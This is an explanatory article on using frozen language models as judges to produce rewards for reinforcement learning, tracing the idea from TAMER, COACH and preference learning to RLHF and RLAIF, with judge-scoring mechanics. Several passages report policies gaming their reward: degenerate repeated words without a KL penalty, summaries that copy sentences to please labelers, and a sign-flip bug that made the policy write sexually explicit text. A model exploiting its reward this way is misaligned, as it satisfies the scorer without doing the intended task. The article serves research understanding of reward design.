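# Using frozen language models as judges to scale reward-model feedback

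## The training loop and where the judge sits

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Video games have a built-in score, but much of what people want from a language model, such as a clear explanation or a good summary, does not. Developers long relied on human judgement for these tasks, which is slow and expensive. Many now use a second language model instead. They give a general-purpose model a prompt that describes good work and use its verdicts as the feedback. If they never retrain that model for the job, it is called a frozen judge.

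Summarizing forum posts is a convenient running example. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks what to bring on his first ever date the next day. He is nervous, and he and the girl will cycle half an hour to the beach. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries mentioned the girl and the beach but left out that this was a first date. A model trained further with human feedback included the first date, the cycling and the nerves.

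Most readers would pick the second summary, but it is hard to write a rule that picks it. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure at the time, counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference. It agreed with human labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the feedback-trained model.

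The model being trained is the **policy**. Given a post, it assigns a probability to every possible summary and writes one by sampling a token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The finished summary gets a number, the **reward**. In OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, training ran for a million episodes, in each of which the policy summarized one post and received one reward. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the model that training can change, so that summaries that scored better than expected become more probable and those that scored worse become less probable. The reward comes with no explanation, so if it favours long summaries, the policy will drift towards writing them, regardless of what anyone intended.

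To tell whether a response is better than expected, training needs an estimate of the expected reward. Stiennon and colleagues trained an extra network to predict it. A popular newer method instead has the policy write several responses to the same prompt, called a **response group**, and compares their rewards with each other. Suppose four summaries of the beach post score 4, 6, 6 and 8. The average is 6, so training reinforces the 8, suppresses the 4 and leaves the other two roughly alone. If all four had scored 6, the policy would have learned nothing from the post. Even a perfectly fair judge is therefore useless here if it cannot tell the responses apart. For this reason, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of language-model judges that samples eight responses per query, tracks how often a judge gives a whole group the same reward.

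The last piece of the loop is a brake. The **KL penalty** (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the full reward for a summary $y$ of a post $x$ as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

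where $r$ is the score, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ are the probabilities that the current and the starting model give to that summary, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a summary that the policy has become a hundred times as likely to write loses about 0.23. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those on which the scorer learned to score.

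### Three ways to produce the reward

If people scored every summary, a million episodes would require a million human judgements, and the training run would sit idle waiting for them. The usual solution is to collect **preference pairs**, each made up of two summaries of the same post with the better one marked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), notes that comparing answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch. A **reward model** then learns from the pairs. It is typically a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number, and it is trained to give the preferred summary a higher number than the other. OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons from the project, so the final run used about fifteen rewards from the reward model for every human comparison.

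That leaves two places where a language model could replace the people. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tried both in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and compared them with the original method on the same Reddit posts.

With human labels, the procedure above is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on OpenAI's human comparisons and used it to train the policy.

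Using a judge as the labeler changes only the source of the labels. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, received a post and two summaries and chose between the summaries. A much smaller model from the same family then learned those choices and became the reward model, and policy training went ahead as before. This is distilled feedback, since the small model learns the large one's preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), which shares its title with the survey, traces the name "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" to Anthropic's work on a method called Constitutional AI.

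When the judge scores summaries directly, training needs neither the pairs nor the reward model. Each time the policy writes a summary, the judge rates it from 1 to 10, and that rating, rescaled to between −1 and 1, is the reward. Lee and colleagues used a small judge for this to save computing.

| | People label | A judge labels | A judge scores directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the verdicts | Hired labelers | A prompted language model | A prompted language model |
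| Object of each verdict | A pair of responses | A pair of responses | One response, fresh from the policy |
| Source of the reward during training | Reward model | Reward model | The judge |
| Verdicts needed | One per pair | One per pair | One per response in training |
| Cost of changing the standard | New instructions, labels and reward model | New prompt, labels and reward model | New prompt |

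The two judge columns differ in when the judge runs. A judge that labels finishes before the policy starts training. The policy then trains against only the reward model, so there are two possible sources of error. The judge may depart from human judgment, and the reward model may copy the judge imperfectly. Direct scoring uses the judge during training, which removes the second source. It also removes the problem of a reward model going stale as the policy's writing changes, which was one of Lee and colleagues' reasons for proposing it. But it requires running a full language model on every response. At the scale of OpenAI's summarizer, that is a million judge calls instead of about 65,000.

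Developers often combine these arrangements. In the final reinforcement learning stage described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), fixed rules check some outputs, a prompted model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) scores others against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores those with no reference. *AutoRule* (2025) computes a single reward by adding the share of listed rules that a judge finds satisfied to an ordinary reward model's score, then subtracting a KL penalty. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a set of models, judges score reasoning, style and adherence to a written constitution, while human experts' preferences serve as the test of whether such a reward measures what its designers want. The experts write and check the standard, and the judge applies it thousands of times.

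### What "frozen" means

A frozen judge's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, but this is usually true of an ordinary reward model as well. Developers train the reward model, stop, and then train the policy against it. Some periodically build a new reward model using the latest policy's outputs, but its weights still stay fixed within each round.

Unlike a reward model, a frozen judge has not been trained on preference labels for the task. Lee and colleagues use the term "off-the-shelf" for a model that has had general pre-training or instruction-tuning (training to follow instructions) but no fine-tuning for the specific job. Its standard for a good summary therefore has to come from the prompt and from what the model already associates with the prompt's words. A developer who decides that summaries should mention the writer's mood can add a sentence to the prompt, whereas a reward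 model would need new labels and another round of training because its standard is stored in its weights.

Some cases near the border help to fix the definition:

- *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) first trains models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to be judges, and then trains policies against them. Those are fine-tuned judges, however still they stand during the policy's training.
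- A frozen judge need not be larger than the policy, or even a different model. One baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses an untouched copy of the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, to mark the policy's answers as correct or not. The baseline adapts a "self-rewarding" method in which the policy judges its own responses, so that the scorer changes whenever the policy does. Keeping a separate copy stops that.
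- Worked examples in the prompt leave a judge frozen, since they change no weights.
- A judge behind a paid service is frozen only as long as the vendor leaves it alone. Lee and colleagues warn that the PaLM 2 models on Google's cloud are subject to change and that exact reproduction of their results is not guaranteed.

(The KL penalty also requires a frozen model, the copy of the policy from before training. It supplies probabilities and judges nothing.)

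A frozen judge is still shaped by human preferences. Lambert notes that AI companies train their leading models extensively for judging, because both the companies and their customers use them that way. Such a model has already been trained on human opinions about good answers, on other tasks and under instructions that the person writing the summary prompt has probably never seen. Freezing it only rules out correction from labels on this task. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites using a record of a model's interaction with them, describes the tradeoff. An off-the-shelf judge provides the abilities of the best available models without further training, while a reward model with enough data from the task can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

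### What "scaling feedback" can mean

The usual argument for a frozen judge is that it scales feedback. Scaling feedback can mean getting more labels, cheaper labels, faster labels, or labels for tasks that people judge poorly, and people who argue for AI feedback easily switch between these meanings.

Lower cost is the easiest advantage to establish. Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling one pair of Reddit summaries with GPT-4 cost about 6 cents at the prices of the time, compared with about 67 cents for Google's human annotation service. The GPT-4 figure covered two calls, one for each order of the summaries, with about 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens per call. For a dataset the size of OpenAI's, the totals would be roughly $3,900 and $43,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of training labelers and setting up the judge. The gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026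 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs under a cent.

A judge is also faster than human labelers. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of labeler hours, and the researchers spent much of their own time on quality control. A judge can label many pairs in parallel overnight. Direct scoring depends on this speed, because no team of people could keep up with a policy that produces new responses all day.

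When labels are cheap and fast, it is easy to collect more of them, but the extra labels may help less than expected. When Stiennon and colleagues varied the number of human comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000, each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8 points. These figures are for human labels on one task, so they are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that ten times as many labels would improve the reward by much less than a factor of ten.

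Replacing people with a judge is not enough to get reliable labels for tasks that people judge poorly. Stiennon and colleagues named labeling such tasks as the goal that interested them most, and suggested training systems that help people evaluate while leaving the verdict to the person. A judge will score a summary of a 300-page contract as readily as one of the beach post, but that is no evidence that the score is right. The usual check is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's, which is less reliable when people judge poorly. If the obstacle is time, an expert could still read the whole contract for a small sample of cases and test the judge on those. That isn't possible if nobody knows what a good answer looks like.

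Collecting more labels does not correct a judge's bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers, for example, agreed with each other only 73% of the time when comparing Reddit summaries. Random errors like these tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. But if a judge slightly prefers longer summaries, that preference does not average out, and more labels only train the reward model to reproduce it more precisely.

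## How agents learned from human scores and comparisons

Reward models came out of about a decade of research on games and robots, in which a person watched an agent act and gave it feedback. In the early methods, the person scored the agent's actions live. In later methods, the person compared recordings instead, and the training loop for OpenAI's summarizer came from these later methods. Researchers still work on both approaches. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, counts live human feedback and learning from preferences among twelve families of methods that adapt an agent's reward as it learns.

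### Scoring an agent live

Someone watching a game of Tetris can often see that a move was bad without being able to program a better player. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement", built a training method on that ability. A trainer watches the agent and sends a positive or negative signal, for instance by pressing a button, when a move looks good or bad. The agent does not receive the game's own score.

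A TAMER agent treats each of these signals as a label on the move it has just made, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would treat them as rewards and try to maximise their total over the whole game. The TAMER agent fits a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$, which predicts the signal the trainer would give for action $a$ in situation $s$, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores future signals because the trainer has presumably considered where a move leads before praising it. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out which of many earlier moves deserves the credit for a reward that arrives much later, one of the harder problems in reinforcement learning.

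In Tetris, the agent describes each possible move by how it would change various features of the board, and predicts the trainer's score as a weighted sum of those changes. If it predicts 0.2 for a move and the trainer gives it a 1, the error is 0.8, and the agent adjusts each weight in proportion to both the error and the change in that feature. If the trainer presses nothing, the agent leaves the weights unchanged, since the trainer may have looked away. The predicted scores can be inaccurate as long as they rank the available moves as the trainer would, because the agent will still pick the same moves.

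Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that on many tasks an agent could always take the top-ranked move without getting stuck in an early bad habit. A good trainer keeps punishing a bad move until its predicted score drops below that of another move, which the agent then tries. The approach fails when there is a better move that the trainer doesn't know about.

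With TAMER, the Tetris agent cleared about 66 lines in its third game. Knox and Stone compared it with four self-taught programs. By that point, one cleared about five lines and the other three were still playing at random. With more practice, three of the four far surpassed the human-trained agent. A genetic algorithm cleared 586,103 lines in a game after 3,000 games of training. Human feedback took little of the trainer's time. In the 2009 experiments, Tetris trainers could expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of actual training, according to the instructions on the *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009).

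TAMER's inventors noticed a weakness in their method. They suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so an action that earns praise early in training earns none later. They called human feedback a "moving target" and chose a learning method that keeps updating, but they did not test this suspicion.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were asked to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, they moved a slider marked with punishments at one end and treats at the other, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50. The dog took three scripted walks. The first two differed between groups, but on the third, every participant saw the same safe but roundabout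 route. Participants therefore scored the same first step of that walk with different expectations.

| The dog's first two walks | Mean score for the same later step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight across the green | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: the roundabout route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who were used to a bad dog tended to praise the step, and the others tended to punish it. Scores varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points, but the difference between the first group and each of the others was statistically significant.

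MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that human feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the **advantage** of an action:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as usual, and $V(s)$ is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, $V$ is about 1 and the middle action's advantage is about +1. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, $V$ is about 3 and the middle action's advantage is about −1. Subtracting a response group's average reward from each reward in the group gives much the same quantity. The claim is that human trainers do this kind of subtraction in their heads.

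The dog experiment only partly supports the claim. If participants' scores were true advantages, a dog repeating its usual route would score about zero, and the dog that had previously known the best route would score lowest. Participants punished the repeating dog at least as hard as that dog. Their scores clearly depended on the dog's past behaviour, but they were not strictly advantages.

MacGlashan and colleagues then built an algorithm on the idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It has no model of the trainer. The trainer's signal $f$ goes straight into the update of the policy's weights $\theta$:

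$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make action $a$ more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Praise moves the weights in that direction, punishment moves them the other way, and silence leaves them unchanged. Because people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, the version for live use applies each signal to what the agent was doing a moment earlier. It also spreads some of the signal over earlier actions, so a trainer can reward a whole sequence.

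The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. It learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including following a pink ball, backing away from it, and travelling back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer taught in parts.

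TAMER had a problem with forgetting learned behavior, which MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated with a robot. They used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The burst had added up to a large number, so the single reward lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

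The robot tests are little more than a demonstration, because the only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew the algorithm and deliberately used the teaching strategies it was designed for. A later version for neural networks has the same problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained agents in Minecraft to find a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room, from screen pixels alone. Training took fewer than a hundred feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes. Two co-authors did the training, with the game slowed to four actions per second. They did give less feedback as the agent improved, as the advantage theory predicts.

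Live scoring works well only if the algorithm uses the scores as the trainer means them. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined three things a trainer might mean by a score: the immediate reward for a step, whether the step matches what the trainer would have done, or the step's advantage. They showed that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under the first two because it gives distant rewards the same weight as near ones. In their example, COACH chooses a path that offers about 14 over a longer time over one that offers about 10 right away, even when quick rewards count for much more in the task. Their corrected version converges under all three meanings. TAMER did badly in their tests when the scores were immediate rewards, because it assumes the trainer has already accounted for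 later rewards.

Human trainers don't say which meaning they intend their feedback to have. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others mostly punished and some barely responded at all. In another experiment it covers, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by changing their instructions, and the agent had to interpret silence accordingly to do well. The survey also reports that agents trained through live scoring with a neural-network version of TAMER played better than their own trainers.

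### Choosing between two clips

Live scoring also requires a person to be present while the agent learns. That is practical for a robot that learns in two minutes, but a neural network learning an Atari game from scratch may need thousands of hours of play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided the need for a person to score all of that play by training a reward model on a small number of human judgements and using it to score the rest. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

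Their system runs the following steps in parallel and repeats them throughout training:

1. The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and the system saves short clips, one to two seconds long.
2. A person sees two clips side by side and picks the one "in which better things happen". The person can also call a tie or click "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.
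4. The policy trains to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
5. The system picks new pairs from the changed policy's clips and sends them to the person.

Step 3 has to turn choices into numbers. The reward model gives a reward to every moment of a clip, and the rewards add up to a total, $R_A$ for clip A and $R_B$ for clip B. The **Bradley–Terry model**, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, converts the totals into the probability that a person prefers A:

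$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. Suppose the reward model's totals are 1.2 for clip A and 0.4 for clip B. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69.

After the person chooses, the **cross-entropy loss** measures how far off the prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the person picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the person picks B, it is $-\log 0.31$, or about 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the loss. A choice of A widens the gap between the totals a little, while a choice of B narrows it with a gradient a bit more than twice as large (0.69 against 0.31). For a tie,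 the loss is the average of the two, here about 0.77. This average is lowest when the totals are equal.

The probability depends only on the gap between the two totals, so 11.2 and 10.4 give the same probability as 1.2 and 0.4. The zero point of the rewards is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards before using them to train the policy. The person also never says which moment of a clip was good, so the reward model has to infer this from many pairs, much as one might work out grocery prices from many receipts that show only totals.

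Under the plain formula, a single wrong key press can cause a large correction in the wrong direction. If the two clips' totals differ by 8, the formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being preferred, so choosing it by mistake produces a loss of about 8. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from falling below 0.05 and caps the loss at about 3.

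The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons to help choose which pairs to show. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most, to focus human time where the answer was least certain. Results were mixed, and on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a built-in score, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. They also used a synthetic labeler, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true score, to see how much human error hurt the agent's performance.

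On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, 700 labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. But they were better on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to help.

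Atari was harder, but with 5,500 human labels per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of seven games. They often did about as well with human labels as with 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat the ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which rarely passed another car by chance and so had little to learn from. People gave the human-trained agent credit for any progress towards passing. Each of these 2017 results with human labels comes from a single training run.

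The method could also teach behaviour that nobody had written a score for. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which were collected in less than an hour.

In one side experiment, the researchers collected all of the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the reward model had never seen, where its rewards were only partly right. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. To avoid this problem, called staleness, the loop keeps sending new clips to the person.

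### From clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Two of the four tasks were to continue a book passage, one in a happy style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

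Text takes longer to read than a two-second clip takes to watch, so Ziegler and colleagues had labelers choose the best of four responses. That way, a labeler reads the article once and gets more out of it. The loss is a direct extension of the Bradley–Terry one. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_0$ to $y_3$, of which the labeler picks $y_b$, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{e^{r(x,y_0)} + e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)} + e^{r(x,y_3)}}$$

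With only two responses, this is the same formula as before. The reward $r$ is now a single score for the whole response rather than a sum over moments. The reward model starts as a copy of GPT-2 because scoring a response requires understanding its text.

Unlike a game agent, which can only press the buttons it has, a language model can produce any string of words, including strings that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, in the same form that Stiennon and colleagues used a year later. When Ziegler's team left the penalty out of a test run that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy's text broke down into strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In the style tasks, labelers judged only how happy or descriptive a passage was, so the penalty also had to keep it coherent and on topic.

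There is an exact formula for the policy that would do best under such a reward. If $\rho$ is the starting model, it is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news summaries. At that setting, if two summaries start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy writes it 2.7 times as often as the other. If it scores 0.5 higher, the ratio is about 150. A small error in the reward model can therefore greatly change what the policy writes, and a larger $\beta$ reduces the effect. For the style tasks, the researchers chose how far the policy should move from GPT-2 and let the training program adjust $\beta$, by up to 2% at a time, to keep it at that distance.

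Ziegler and colleagues also compared two ways of collecting labels. In **offline** collection, people judge only the starting model's responses, and the reward model is finished before the policy's training begins. In **online** collection, people keep judging responses from the current policy. They rebuilt the reward model 19 times during an online run and paused the policy's training whenever the labelers fell behind.

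Offline collection was good enough for the style tasks. After 5,000 labels, evaluators preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Neither online collection nor increasing the number of labels to 20,000 improved the results. Evaluators also preferred the trained model 77% of the time over one trained on an automatic classifier of positive product reviews.

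For the summaries, the researchers used 60,000 labels, and collecting them online seemed to help. Evaluators preferred the online model's Reddit summaries to the offline model's 64% of the time according to the detailed results, or 71% according to the introduction. A benefit from online collection is plausible, given what happened in Pong, but the evidence is thin. The experiments were too expensive to repeat many times, and in the same evaluations, a model trained on 30,000 labels beat one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases.

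Online collection was also hard to run because a bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and the labeling company had to check quality quickly. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting a batch of labels, freezing the reward model while the policy trains, then collecting new labels on the new policy's outputs and repeating the process.

Evaluators preferred the policy's Reddit summaries to human-written ones a suspiciously high 96% of the time. The policy had mostly learned to copy. On Reddit posts, 71% of its sentences came word for word from the post, and on news articles 98% did. A simple program that copies the first three sentences did slightly better with evaluators than the policy did.

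Copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying policy were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, but that doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences so strongly to good human summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, the human labels shared a bias toward copying, which the reward model learned and the policy then learned to satisfy.

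Another accident showed that a policy will follow its reward even when the reward is wrong. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy trained towards whatever labelers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and when the researchers woke up the next morning, the policy was writing only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

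### Time, money and disagreement

All of these methods depend on people, who are slow. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips, and the researchers estimated about five hours for 5,000 labels, or 1,000 an hour. Comparing text takes much longer. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeler hours to collect about 65,000 comparisons, a few dozen an hour at best.

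Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy for two million episodes. Scoring every response would have taken people about 2,800 hours at five seconds each, and five seconds is far too little time to read a news article. They used 60,000 human labels, about one for every 33 episodes.

Human labels were cheap at first. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips cost about $36, or 0.7 cents each, while the computing for a training run cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues saw little point in reducing the number of labels much further, because computing already cost nearly as much as the labels. Comparisons of text cost more. Lee and colleagues put the cost of one human comparison of Reddit summaries at 67 cents, more than ninety times as much as an Atari comparison, although part of the difference arises because the Atari figure is a minimum-wage estimate and the Reddit figure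 is a commercial price.

The price per label also excludes the cost of finding reliable labelers. Ziegler and colleagues' contractor, Scale AI, mixed in test questions with known answers and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. The test answers and rejected work cost money but weren't used to train the reward model. In a short project, this overhead could easily exceed the cost of the labels.

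Spending more does not make people agree. Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same response out of four:

| Who chose | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two hired labelers | 38% | 46% |
| One researcher and one labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

Even the researchers, who had designed the tasks and were trying to be consistent, disagreed on nearly four choices in ten. There is no agreed way to compare a summary that is accurate but leaves out the main point with one that covers everything but gets a name wrong. On Reddit summaries, the hired labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance, but it would also be consistent with the labelers sharing a standard that the researchers had not intended,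 such as a preference for copied sentences.

Asking for scores caused more problems than asking for choices. In an early version, labelers rated responses from 1 to 10. Even good labelers used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the policy's improving output, much like the trainers of the virtual dog. When most ratings were 7s and 8s, a careless worker could pass the quality checks by giving everything similar scores.

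Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two people who disagree about its worst fault may still agree that both faults are real. When labelers only choose between summaries, it takes many answers to tell an honest difference of opinion from carelessness. In online training there was no time to collect that many, and the reward model might already have trained on some of a bad worker's labels before the checks identified that worker.

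## How a prompted model turns a response into a score

Unlike a human labeler, who presses a key, a language model answers with text, so a developer has to choose what to ask it and how to turn the answer into a number. Some common choices throw away much of the information in the judge's answer.

### Inside one judge call

The prompt that Lee and colleagues used to compare two summaries of a Reddit post has four parts. The first part is the instructions, which define a good summary as a shorter text that keeps the essence of the original and explain four criteria: coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Coverage is poor, for example, if someone who read only the summary would miss several important facts. The second part is optional and gives worked examples, each with a post, two summaries and the right answer. The third part is the post and the two summaries to be judged. The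 prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the model should write 1 or 2 next.

Their prompt for scoring a single summary is much shorter. It tells the model to act as an expert rater and give a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). It doesn't define a good summary, so the model has to use its own standard.

Judging against a rubric requires a more carefully worded prompt. In the standard prompt from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the judge receives a conversation and one criterion, and returns an explanation and a true-or-false verdict in a machine-readable format. If the criterion has several parts, the response must meet all of them. If the criterion lists examples after "such as", the response need not include every one. Much of the prompt deals with criteria that describe faults. When the criterion is that a response is too wordy, the right verdict on a concise response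 is "false", even though being concise is good. A judge that reverses these verdicts rewards wordiness instead of penalizing it.

A developer can also ask for reasoning before the answer. Lee and colleagues did this in two calls. They first asked the model to explain which summary was better, then repeated the prompt with that explanation added and asked it to answer 1 or 2.

### Reading a single mark

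The simplest way to read a mark is to take the token to which the judge gives the highest probability. Lee and colleagues instead used all ten marks, weighting each by its probability:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Suppose the judge gives a summary a 0.2 chance of a 6, 0.5 of a 7 and 0.3 of an 8. Weighting each mark by its probability gives a score of 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. If the chances for another summary are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, its weighted score is 6.9. The most likely mark is 7 in both cases, so a developer who kept only that mark would score the two summaries the same.

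*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the weighted average with the most likely answer, using four judge models and pairs of responses for which people had already picked the better one. The weighted average matched the human choice more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties explain most of the gap. When judges scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the weighted average picked the response people preferred about 70% of the time.

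A finer scale alone is not enough to prevent ties. With 99 possible marks instead of nine, GPT-4o's most likely marks tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs. Rounding the weighted average to the nearest mark cut ties from 16% to 3%.

The same idea works for yes-or-no questions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probability of "yes" as a share of the total for "yes" and "no":

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{q(\text{yes})}{q(\text{yes}) + q(\text{no})}$$

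Here $q$ is the total probability of all the tokens that express the same verdict, such as "Yes" and "yes". Two responses with values of 0.55 and 0.95 would both get a plain "yes", although the judge's confidence is much higher for the second.

Reading probabilities has practical limits. Some paid services reveal only the 20 most likely tokens. Reasoning before scoring also leaves less to average, because the model then tends to put most of the probability on the score its explanation reached. In Wang and colleagues' tests, reasoning first reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's marks from about 10% of the scale to 4%. It also lowered Llama's accuracy with weighted marks from 79.3% to 72.7% on one of the two test sets. But small models often needed the reasoning when choosing between two responses, and Lee and colleagues found that it slightly improved a large judge's choices between summaries.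 Scoring both with and without reasoning is worth testing for a given judge and task.

### Reading a choice between two responses

To score a pair of responses, Lee and colleagues took the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to 1. Judges often favour the response in a particular position, whether first or second, so the researchers asked twice, swapping the order, and averaged the results. For example, a summary that gets 0.70 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second averages 0.575. A judge with no position preference would give the same score both times. Here, coming first seems to raise the score about 0.125 above the average.

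The average can train a reward model directly, without rounding it to a win. The cross-entropy loss becomes

$$-0.575 \log p - 0.425 \log (1-p)$$

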